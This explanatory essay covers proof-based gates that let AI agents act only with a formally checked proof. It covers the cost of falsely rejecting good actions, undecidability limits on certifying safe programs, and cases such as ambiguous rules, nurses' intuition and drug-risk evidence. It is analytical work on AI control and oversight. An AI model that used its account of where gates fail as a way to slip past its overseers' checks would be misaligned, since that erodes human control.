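# The competitiveness cost of rejecting good AI actions that cannot be formally justified

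## What it means to require a proof before an AI acts

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by paying bills, booking travel, editing files or sending messages. Its owner mostly relies on written instructions and the agent's training to control it, but neither guarantees that it will comply. A proof gate is stricter. It lets an action run only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof, in a fixed formal language, that the action meets stated rules, and a small program verifies the proof.

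*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for controlling very capable AI through mathematics, argued that people can demand such proofs even from systems whose inner workings nobody understands, because a proof's validity does not depend on the motives of whatever produced it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common vocabulary for a wider family of such schemes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presented a version for agents that use software tools one call at a time, and the example below is modeled on its payment ledger.

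### One invoice, step by step

A small company gives its agent a budget of €10,000 a month. By the 20th the agent has committed €7,400. A printing firm sends an invoice for €1,850, and the agent's proposed action is to pay it.

The specification states formally what an action must or must not cause. Here it has one requirement, that the month's commitments never exceed €10,000. It sets no limit on individual payments because the owner does not care about them.

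The world model is the formal description of how actions affect the world. In the ledger of Ciliberto and colleagues, the payment tool writes an entry with the payee and a maximum amount before requesting a payment instruction from the provider with that maximum as its spending limit. The model therefore allows the ledger either to stay unchanged or to gain one entry. It also relies on the provider's promise that charges, including fees, will stay within the limit. Each charge is then at most its limit, which is at most the amount in its ledger entry, so actual spending across all payments cannot exceed the ledger's total.

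From the specification, the model and the current ledger, the gate works out what the agent has to prove. Write B for the budget, b for the total already in the ledger and q for the new amount. Every outcome that the model allows must leave the total at or below B, which comes down to

b + q ≤ B, or in this case 7,400 + 1,850 = 9,250 ≤ 10,000.

The gate forms this statement itself. An agent free to choose its own could prove something true and beside the point.

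The agent now supplies a proof, which standard software finds immediately for a sum like this. The checker, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects proofs, tests each step against the rules of the fixed language. If every step follows, the tool pays the printing firm. Otherwise, no money moves, and the agent receives an error message and can try a different proof or payment. If the invoice had been for €2,900, the statement would have been false and would have had no proof.

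### Why checking is the easy half

This division of labour comes from Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper on how a host computer can safely run a program written by a stranger. The host publishes a safety policy, the stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The host has to trust only its own policy and the simple program that checks the proof. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

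This approach is worthwhile only if checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, a claim Necula qualified with "believed to be". A formal proof is a string of symbols, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed. Finding a proof means searching through those candidates, while a checker only has to read one string from start to end. They cite a checker for Metamath, a proof language that can express mainstream mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

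An early experiment measured how much longer it takes to find a proof than to check one. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wrote four programs, each under fifty instructions, that sort network traffic inside the core of an operating system. Their prover, which they called a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a safety proof when it needed no human help. The checker, about five pages of C code, validated each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, so the search took thousands of times longer than the check.

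This asymmetry is convenient for a gate on AI actions. The agent, which nobody has to trust, does the computationally demanding and unreliable work of finding a proof, and the checker that people must trust stays small. Language models have also become good at finding formal proofs, which Ciliberto and colleagues give as one reason for returning to the idea now.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can err by letting a bad action through or by stopping a good one. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gives an everyday example of both errors in *Soundness and Completeness*. A traveller reads over breakfast about banks that let fraudulent card payments through, then goes to check out of the hotel and finds that the bank has blocked the traveller's own card.

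| | The gate accepts | The gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** (safe and beneficial) | The agent pays an invoice that fits the budget | False rejection: the invoice fits, and the agent cannot pay it |
| **Bad action** | False acceptance: the agent overspends | The gate stops an overspend |

A gate is sound if it never accepts an action that breaks the specification, and complete if it accepts every action that meets it. A gate can be made sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, so Ciliberto and colleagues want any evaluation to report finished tasks alongside violations and rejected calls. The false rejection rate is the share of good actions that the gate rejects. If an agent proposes 200 good payments in a month and the gate stops six, the rate is 3%, though how much this matters depends a great deal on which payments it stops.

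Soundness and completeness describe how well the gate matches its specification, whereas the rows of the table sort actions by their effects in the world. A gate can therefore match its specification and still pass bad actions or reject good ones. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. A sound gate could pass a booking with mismatched dates, which would make the trip useless. A specification can also be too strict. If the €10,000 limit is a typing error for €100,000, even a complete gate will reject most of what the company needs.

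A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. Whether b + q ≤ B is decidable, because a program can add b and q and compare the sum with B. A gate that faced only decidable questions could answer them itself and would not need a supplied proof. Languages that can describe programs or open-ended plans contain questions that no procedure can answer in every case, and impossibility theorems show that this limits every gate that uses such a language. The gate can still accept a particular action when someone supplies a proof, but a failed search for a proof reveals little, because the action may break the rule or the prover may have needed more time.

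### Four reasons why a good payment fails

Suppose the owner adds a rule that the agent may pay only for work of decent quality. The brochures have arrived, and anyone who looks at them can see that they are fine. The gate's language can express amounts, dates and payees but not "decent", so the agent cannot state its good reason to pay. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty about "harm", a word with disputed edge cases. Ciliberto and colleagues partly solve this by letting the parties name an expert in advance, such as a human reviewer or an AI model with a fixed prompt. A proof may then cite the expert's recorded verdict, but it establishes only that the expert approved the brochures, and the expert could be wrong.

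In another month, the language is adequate but a premise is missing. The printing firm has moved abroad, and the provider now adds a transfer fee on top of the limit. The fee is €12 in practice, which would bring the month's total to €9,262. The language can express "the fee is at most €20", but nobody has added that statement to the world model. The proof fails because the model allows fees large enough to break the budget. Somebody has to look up the provider's terms and vouch for them. The problem extends well beyond bookkeeping. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

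Sometimes a proof exists but the prover does not find it in time. For example, several agents might share the €10,000 while refunds and currency conversions are pending. The invoice fits within the limit whatever order these settle in, but a proof has to cover every order, and the search takes forty minutes. By then the ledger has changed. Ciliberto and colleagues give each request a window of validity, and a proof found after the window closes cannot authorise the request. The agent may ask for a longer window, but it must then prove that the payment is safe in every state that could arise during that time, which is harder.

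The last cause is approximation. Suppose the ledger stands at €9,000, including €2,600 for the limit on a hotel card that was eventually charged only €900. The design never lowers an entry, because late charges may still arrive. Real spending is €7,300, and the €1,850 invoice would bring it to €9,150, but the ledger would show €10,850, so the gate rejects the payment. The checking rule can also be too coarse. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a €2,000 budget for three hotel nights, which a simple checker might enforce by capping each night at €600. The cap is safe, but it rules out one night at €900 and two at €500, which together cost €1,900.

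Better automated provers can help with some of these causes but not all. They can remove the late proofs. A program can list all strings of symbols in order of length and check each one, so in principle it will eventually find any proof that exists, and better search shortens the wait. Better provers can also remove some of the approximation. If the gate accepts a proof about the total in place of the cap on each night, a capable prover can get the €900 booking through. No prover can help with the hotel card, because the statement to be proved is false of the ledger, even if the payment would be harmless in reality.

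A better prover also can't supply a missing fact about the world or a missing word in the language. In the packet experiment, Necula and Lee's prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a new axiom of arithmetic, and they expected stronger provers to manage most such facts unaided. But no prover can work out a bank's fees from arithmetic. An AI system could draft the missing premise, or a definition of "decent quality". However, while a wrong proof fails the check, a wrong premise in the world model can let bad actions through with valid proofs. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the premise, which is slow work.

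### What a false rejection costs

The competitiveness cost of a gate is the value, speed or customers that a gated system loses to an ungated one. Suppose the invoice in the earlier example offers a 2% discount for payment within a week. If the gate blocks the payment and the week runs out, the company loses €37. It would lose more if a printing firm stopped deliveries, and in medicine or emergency repair, a blocked action can defeat the whole purpose of having the agent.

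Delay counts separately because it affects good actions that the gate eventually accepts as well as those it rejects. The requirement also adds proof effort, which consists of the computing time for the search and the human work of writing the specification and the world model and keeping both up to date. Dalrymple and colleagues, who want guaranteed systems to stay competitive with systems that lack guarantees, conceded in 2024 that strong guarantees demand a great deal of specialised labour from developers, even for fairly simple properties of software. If rejected actions go to a person who may allow them, which is known as human fallback, the company also pays for review labour. If a person must approve every action, the agent offers little advantage over having that person do the work.

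The remaining part of the cost is the loss of users who switch the gate off or move to a competitor that never had one. Unlike the other parts, this one also removes the safety benefit, because the gate can't block unsafe actions where it isn't running. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this by law, with global standards under which powerful hardware runs only code that carries a proof of compliance. That would keep users from leaving if every country with such hardware enforced the standards. The lost discounts and hours of review would remain, as would the pressure to repeal the rule.

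Without such a law, AI systems with a proof gate must compete against systems without one. The obvious way to reduce their disadvantage is selective gating, which demands proofs only for actions classed as high-stakes, runs the rest under lighter checks, and sends rejected actions to a person. Whether this works depends partly on whether the gate's benefits cover its costs and partly on which good actions it stops, since the high-stakes actions may well be the hardest to justify formally. The gate must reject few enough good actions, at a low enough cost, that people leave it switched on.

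## Why every sound rulebook rejects some safe programs

The payment gate had an easy task because it only compared a sum with a budget. Many agents also write programs and submit them to run. A program can loop without limit and make its next action depend on any calculation, so a gate that approves it in advance has to establish that everything it could ever do is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that every sound gate of this kind rejects some safe programs, and no improvement in provers can change that.

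### Rules, programs and certificates

The setting favours the gate, which has an exact statement of the rules, can read the program's code and can take as long as it needs. The programs are written in a language that can express any computation, and they can use unlimited time and memory.

A rulebook R is a finite text that describes a set of programs. Pérez-Acle counts it as checkable if every program in the set has a certificate, which is finite evidence that the program belongs. One fixed verifier V, a program that always finishes, checks the certificates. A program p is in the set exactly when V(R, p, c) = 1 for some certificate c. A proof gate fits this definition, with the proof as c and the proof checker as V. So would a gate that accepted other evidence, such as a test log. If a program has no certificate, a search for one never ends.

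Pérez-Acle studies three rules, or norms, separately. The safety norm forbids one particular operation, which the paper pictures as opening a safe. The confidentiality norm requires a program that receives a secret bit to publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1, though the timing may differ. The response norm requires the program to eventually return a valid answer to every input, with no deadline or standard of quality.

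### Solve this puzzle, then open the safe

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose some procedure D could. Someone could then write a program G that reads another program's text and uses D to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. Running G on its own text makes D's output wrong in either case, so D cannot exist.

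Now suppose that a checkable rulebook contained every safe program and no unsafe one. It would solve the halting problem as follows.

1. Take any program M, the "puzzle", and write a new program p that runs M and opens the safe if M finishes.
2. If M finishes, p is unsafe. If M runs forever, p never reaches the instruction to open the safe, so p is safe.
3. Run M and search for a certificate for p at the same time, alternating single steps.
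4. If M finishes, the run reveals it. If M runs forever, p is safe and has a certificate, which the search eventually finds. No certificate can turn up while M is still going to finish, because the rulebook contains no unsafe programs.

One of the two searches always succeeds, so this procedure would determine for every M whether it finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the rulebook cannot exist. Any sound rulebook must omit infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, someone could add them by hand and obtain the impossible rulebook.

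For some programs, finding the missing certificate would mean solving a famous open problem. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so test runs reveal no fault in the program, but they don't prove that it is safe.

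The link between halting and safety is older than this paper. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued from the same theory in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible, and Pérez-Acle credits them with the puzzle construction.

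Pérez-Acle adds separate treatments of the list of permitted programs and the list of forbidden ones. For the safety norm, a checkable list of unsafe programs can be complete, since the step at which a program opens the safe proves it unsafe. For confidentiality and response, neither list can be complete. A leak may consist of one run publishing a value that the other run never publishes, and an unanswered request is an endless wait, so no finite record can establish either.

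### A program that looks for its own certificate

The puzzle argument shows that omitted programs exist but doesn't identify one, whereas a second argument constructs one for any sound rulebook. The constructed program, q, goes through all possible certificates for q itself, tests each with the rulebook's verifier, and opens the safe if one passes. (A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) If a valid certificate existed, q would open the safe, and the rulebook would contain an unsafe program. Since the rulebook is sound, no valid certificate exists. The program q therefore searches forever without opening the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook omits.

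The text of q consists of the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code. A sound rulebook whose verifier has n bits therefore omits a safe program of about n bits. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case produces a larger rulebook that omits another safe program. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. The extra code added 938 to 949 characters, no certifier accepted its own q, and none of the four programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

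Rejecting q would not drive away any customers, because q does nothing useful. The case is interesting because a person who trusts the rulebook can see that q is safe, although the rulebook rejects it. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) used this kind of gap to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every instance of a task that a human can provably solve.

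In the simplest version of their argument, a program runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the verdict is "always finishes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. An accurate system can't give that verdict, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system itself has to abstain. A version of the theorem closer to a safety gate replaces "always finishes" with "never enters a harmful state".

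These definitions limit what the theorem shows. A system counts as "human-level" only if it succeeds on every instance, so one contrived program disqualifies a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. The people in the argument also use an extra premise, that the system is accurate, and their proof fails if that premise is false. The system itself could prove that the program stops if the system is accurate. But if it then announced that the program stops, the program would loop and the announcement would be wrong. A second system that took the first one's accuracy as an axiom could give the right answer as easily as the people do, though it would fail on some other program.

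The human advantage here therefore comes from standing outside the system, not from better reasoning. When the gate falls back on human review, a reviewer who rightly trusts the gate can allow some safe programs that it cannot, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that any of them do useful work.

### What a time limit buys

One remedy is to stop every program after T steps and check only whether it opens the safe before then. This question is decidable because the gate can run the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can do much better than this on every program.

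The proof uses another program that refers to itself. The program runs the checker on its own code with the limit T, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". Either verdict is wrong if it arrives early enough for the program to respond within T steps. An always-correct checker must therefore run for about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor, even though the program's text grows only with the logarithm of T. In a demonstration with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that ran the program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

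The same argument applies to real computers, whose memory is finite. A program with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, so in principle a checker could follow it until a state repeated. In the worst case, an always-correct checker needs roughly that many steps.

If checking a program with certainty takes as long as running it, the owner may as well run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. Checking in advance can be faster only if the checker may abstain or make mistakes. A proof gate abstains whenever it has no proof, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. It can almost immediately accept a program whose text contains no forbidden operation, whatever the limit. In exchange for this speed, it rejects some safe programs, and the theorem doesn't determine how many.

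### How often this matters

Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often ordinary programs cause trouble, using a minimal computer with four whole-number registers. Its instructions copy, increment, decrement and compare numbers, jump to another instruction, publish a value, perform the forbidden operation or return an answer.

The first experiment ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, restricted to two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program performed its first forbidden operation by step 6. Sound methods, which gave a verdict only on finite evidence, made no mistakes and certified 98.2% of the programs under the safety norm, so at most 1.8% were safe programs left without a certificate. Under the confidentiality norm, the methods certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known.

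The second experiment drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Each test ran a program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden happened. The unsafe programs made up 1.6% of the total and almost always misbehaved early. Among those with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps wrongly permitted 30.2%, and a test of 32 steps wrongly permitted 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more wrongly permitted none at any length.

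These errors under the safety norm are false acceptances, so they cannot be used to estimate how many safe programs a proof gate would reject. The confidentiality results are more relevant to false rejections. When run for 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and running it for up to 4,096 steps did not lower the rate. Pérez-Acle traced the cause at two test lengths, 1,024 and 4,096 steps. At both, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

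Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The evidence supports that for these populations, but the error counts leave out programs whose true status no method could settle, and hard cases are likely to be concentrated among those programs.

Whether the conclusion extends to other programs depends on how one samples them. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov studied Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. They proved that, for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as the machines grow, one procedure can determine whether the machine halts. This works because the machines' memory tape has an end, and most random machines soon run off it. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) points out that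 the argument fails for a tape without an end.

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result". Valmari proved that if a tester for C++ programs never answers wrongly but sometimes abstains, the share of cases it fails to decide does not shrink to zero as programs and their inputs grow. However, the guaranteed share is tiny, at one case in 256¹⁰⁰¹ if the program that the proof constructs against the tester is 1,000 bytes long. Neither kind of theorem gives a usable estimate of a false rejection rate.

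Random programs are also a poor guide to useful ones. A random program contains the forbidden operation only by chance, and it usually either lacks the operation or runs it almost immediately. A bookkeeping agent's program contains payment instructions because its job is to make payments, and it is safe only if its conditions keep the total within the budget. A gate that rejected every program with a payment instruction would be sound and might accept most random programs, but it would be useless to the company.

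Pérez-Acle's third experiment shows how many safe models a crude rule of this kind can reject. It covered every model with three, four or five states in a small class of finite systems, and a simple list accepted a model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The list never accepted an unsafe model, but it rejected 28.1% of the safe models with three states and 52.7% of those with five. All these false rejections came from the crudeness of the list, and a better one would have avoided them. Undecidability played no part, because an exact algorithm exists for finite models.

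An agent can also write its programs so that they are easy to verify. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), made this point against Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers choose which programs to write and can design them to be predictable. An agent searching for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture can stop at a billion, and a gate can then certify that the program finishes. The agent gives up checking larger numbers, but it could never have checked them all.

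The same reply limits Gumbau Mezquita's much stronger conclusion that no genuinely general AI can be certified to remain safe once it modifies itself. A gate can refuse any modification that arrives without a proof, so it does not need a procedure for judging every possible modification. The system may then improve more slowly than a competitor that accepts unproven modifications.

### Choosing what the gate must accept

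Pérez-Acle's positive theorem makes this way out precise. Let P be the set of programs that the rule permits, O the programs that the gate is obliged to admit, and A the programs that it actually admits. The gate does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. A gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. A gate that may leave some programs waiting forever needs only a set A that a checkable rulebook can describe. The proof is short. The programs that a working gate admits form such a set, and anyone who has such a set can build the gate by running its membership test.

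The gate can admit every program in O if O contains only programs of a simple, recognisable form, but the impossibility returns if O contains every safe program. Pérez-Acle's example of a simple form is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which meet all three norms. The Linux kernel's checker for added programs works on the same principle, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

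For competitiveness, O should contain the programs that users would miss. The gate can then reject infinitely many safe programs without losing a customer. But the theorem doesn't show how to find O or A. Pérez-Acle leaves that as further work, to be done for each application separately.

Changing a rule can make compliance easier to confirm. Pérez-Acle proved that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record of events is enough to establish it, and recommends writing rules in that form where possible. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" has this form because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance, whereas a program that has obeyed "never overspends" so far could still break it.

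A gate can still enforce a "never" rule if it checks each action as the program runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that analysis before a run can enforce exactly the decidable policies, while monitoring during the run can enforce more. For agents that call tools, Ray (2026) showed in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate on each call can stop every violation without blocking any compliant run if and only if every violation shows up at a definite point and the gate can tell from the history so far whether that point has come. A budget meets this condition. The puzzle program is no longer a problem either, because the gate can let the puzzle run and block the program if it tries to open the safe.

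Even a gate that checks each action can't enforce some rules, such as Ray's example that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't retract a payment once the money has moved, and blocking the payment may spoil a run that would have sent the confirmation. Unlike advance approval, the gate may also stop a program halfway, after it has booked the flight but before it has booked the hotel.

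Ray measures the burden on users as the probability that the gate alters an action, given that the action complies with the policy. This is close to the false rejection rate, and it is zero in the ideal case, where the gate gets a correct answer to every question on which the policy depends. The gate can get a correct answer when it only has to add up payments. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients also depends on whether a message contains personal data, and only a fallible judge can answer that. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless message, the gate blocks it.

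## Beneficial actions whose justification is hard to formalize

A proof gate rejects many useful actions simply because the fixed language lacks a word or premise that the proof needs, rather than because of undecidability. A competent person could justify these actions in one sentence, as with the brochures of "decent" quality and the unlisted transfer fee.

A good action is hard to justify formally when the owner puts something hard to define in the specification, or when even a simple requirement depends on facts that nobody can list in full. The owner's reasons for wanting the action don't have to be formalized, so an agent can pay for brochures without a formal account of why the company wants them. Six kinds of action are hard to justify in these ways. Each has a workaround that lets some good actions through but leaves part of the judgement to a person, a measurement or an assumption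 that the proof doesn't cover.

### Words without a sharp edge

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a public park to explain how legal rules work. A car is plainly a vehicle, and Hart called such clear cases the rule's core. He called the unclear cases, such as roller skates or a toy car, its "penumbra". Philosophers call words with such unclear cases open-textured, and "reasonable" and "suitable" are far more so than "vehicle".

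Suppose a parks department uses an AI agent to issue entry permits, and the specification forbids permits for vehicles. A family asks to bring roller skates. A park keeper would allow them at once, because the rule is meant to keep traffic away from people on foot. The agent has to prove that skates are not vehicles, but the axioms cover only cars, vans and motorcycles. They don't imply that skates are vehicles or that they aren't, so the verification gate rejects the permit.

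The legal scholar Lon Fuller answered Hart with a harder case, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, so anyone can prove that the permit would break the rule against vehicles in the park. But refusing the permit would be wrong, because a truck on a pedestal endangers nobody. That argument depends on the rule's purpose, and the fixed language contains only the rule.

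*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller meant the truck example as an attack on the core of clear cases itself. If people must know a rule's purpose to tell whether it applies, even the clear cases are clear only because people already understand that purpose. Fuller particularly objected to interpreting rules through the meanings of single words, which is how a formal predicate such as Vehicle(x) works.

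The department could replace the word "vehicle" with a measurable test, such as having a motor of more than 250 watts. This would make the question decidable and allow the skates, but it would also allow a horse and cart and still exclude the memorial. Or the department could appoint a warden whose rulings count as premises, like the named expert in the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues. The memorial could then get its permit, but the warden, rather than the proof, would settle the question that Hart and Fuller argued about.

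### What a nurse notices

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Skilled people rely on details they can't list, and trying to attend to each detail separately can spoil the skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother.

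A hospital agent might be allowed to summon the emergency team only if it can prove that a patient is deteriorating. Suppose a nurse thinks something is wrong with a patient because he doesn't look right, although his pulse, breathing and temperature are all within limits. The agent would have to prove from the nurse's impression that he is deteriorating, when every measurement it could use as a premise suggests that he is not.

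Some of this knowledge can be recorded. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a 2015 review, identified 37 signs behind nurses' worry and sorted them into ten indicators, including agitation and changes in breathing. Seven of the studies it covered reported that nurses worried before vital signs worsened. But one of the ten indicators is "knowing without a rationale", which provides no reason that could be written in a formal language.

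Nurses' hunches about which patients are deteriorating are often good. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, across 31,159 patient-shifts. The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the scores confirmed 380 (77%). A patient's chance of needing a transfer to intensive care was 0.15% on an average day, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. The researchers judged the worry score more accurate than most published scores based on vital signs.

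When nurses rated their worry at 2 or more, they called a doctor or other provider over 90% of the time, so their worry may have helped cause some of the transfers it predicted. The study also could not separate intuition from conscious analysis, so it doesn't show how much of the nurses' skill is tacit.

The score itself is a workaround, because a hospital can adopt the rule that a worry score of 3 permits an emergency call, which makes the proof trivial. The proof then depends entirely on the number the nurse writes down, and reviewers confirmed only 68% of the alarms from nurses with less than a year's experience, compared with 79% for the others. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), the plan for a hospital trial, describes a less direct substitute. Its software estimates risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping,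 on the theory that worried nurses watch a patient more closely. A gate could check that estimate against a threshold, but the proof would then also depend on this unproved theory.

British hospitals take another approach, which is to act on a concern without requiring a reason for it. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need …* (2026) describes Martha's Rule, which lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, trigger an urgent review. That makes sense because an unnecessary review mostly just takes up staff time, whereas the same evidence would not be enough to justify an operation.

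AI researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge will stay tacit. Max Tegmark conjectures in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that a larger share of a neural network's knowledge can be turned into code as the network becomes more intelligent, so very capable systems could export most of their knowledge as verified programs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, predicts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that people will still have to manage the risks of whatever can't be turned into code.

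Even if Tegmark is right, someone must still define "deteriorating" before anyone can prove that a program detects it correctly. Readable code that perfectly copied the nurse's judgement would be easier to inspect, but the nurse might be the only standard to check it against.

### A rowboat and its endless conditions

Suppose a relief agency's AI agent has to send medicine across a river, and there is a rowboat on the bank. The agency requires a proof that any delivery will arrive. A volunteer would reason that boats cross rivers, see nothing wrong with this one, and go.

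To prove that the boat can cross the river, one must also show that it has oars and rowlocks, that these are unbroken and fit each other, and that the hull doesn't leak. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning, calls this the qualification problem. However long the list of conditions gets, someone can think of another. McCarthy imagined posing a river-crossing puzzle to a dunce who proposes a bridge, then a helicopter, and, when told the intended solution, objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

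The difficulty comes from a property of ordinary logic called monotonicity. If a conclusion q follows from a set of facts A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains A:

if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q.

New information can therefore never overturn a valid proof. But learning of a leak would overturn the volunteer's conclusion that the boat will get across, so that conclusion cannot be proved from the facts at hand alone unless they already rule out a leak.

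McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, treats "things that prevent the crossing" as a category and conjectures that it contains only what the known facts force into it. Write P(x) for "x prevents the crossing" and A(P) for the known facts. For any candidate description Φ, circumscription adds the statement

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

In words, if the facts remain true when Φ replaces P, and everything that fits Φ is an obstacle, then there are no other obstacles. If the facts mention no obstacle, we can choose a Φ that nothing fits. Both conditions then hold, so nothing prevents the crossing and the volunteer can set off. If we add the fact that the boat has a leak that prevents the crossing, the facts are no longer true with this Φ, and the conclusion no longer follows.

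A checker can verify each step of such an argument, so machines can handle default reasoning. The weak point is the added statement, which McCarthy calls a conjecture whose correctness depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account. A gate that accepts it will sometimes approve a boat with a leak that nobody has noticed. McCarthy also doubts that probabilities would help, because people assume the normal case before they think of sea monsters, let alone assign them a likelihood.

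In practice, the agency would write a rule with listed exceptions. If an inspector has confirmed the oars, the rowlocks and a dry hull within the last hour, the agent may treat the boat as fit. That lets most good trips go ahead. The proof covers only the listed items, and the agency assumes that they are enough. If it adds a condition after every accident, the gate will reject a growing number of sound boats because nobody has confirmed every condition.

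### Evidence that falls short of proof

A clinic's agent is allowed to order a drug only if it can prove that the drug won't cause a serious reaction. A patient has an infection that the usual antibiotics haven't cleared. A doctor would prescribe a newer antibiotic, which 300 patients have taken without a serious reaction. But those results don't prove that this patient won't have a serious reaction, so the agent can't order the drug.

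The natural alternative is to prove a limit on the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this, since their guarantees can be sound upper bounds on the probability of breaking the specification. If each patient independently has probability p of a reaction, the chance that none of 300 patients reacts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that chance is about 5%, so a statistician who sees no reactions can report with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 1%, and a checker can confirm the arithmetic.

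If the clinic requires a limit of 0.1% instead, the same calculation needs about 3,000 patients without a reaction. Until someone runs a trial ten times as large, the gate will reject the drug even if it is harmless. The calculation also assumes that this patient resembles those in the trial and that the trial's doctors recorded every reaction. Even if both assumptions hold, a method with 95% confidence can give too low a limit up to one time in twenty.

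A cap on the drug's risk also leaves out the danger of not treating the infection. A doctor compares the two risks, but a gate that checks only the cap blocks the drug even when leaving the infection untreated is more dangerous. The same problem arose when a hospital system blocked a risky drug combination involving the blood thinner warfarin. The clinic can add the comparison to the specification, but it then needs a second estimate, with its own assumptions, of the risk to the untreated patient.

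Evidence can also fall short because the science is incomplete. Critics and defenders of proof-based safety have argued about this most directly over whether anyone can prove a DNA sequence harmless. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, should not operate without a proof of safety, and that biochemical design AI should produce only designs provably safe for humans. Andrew Dickson published a critique of this programme in 2024.

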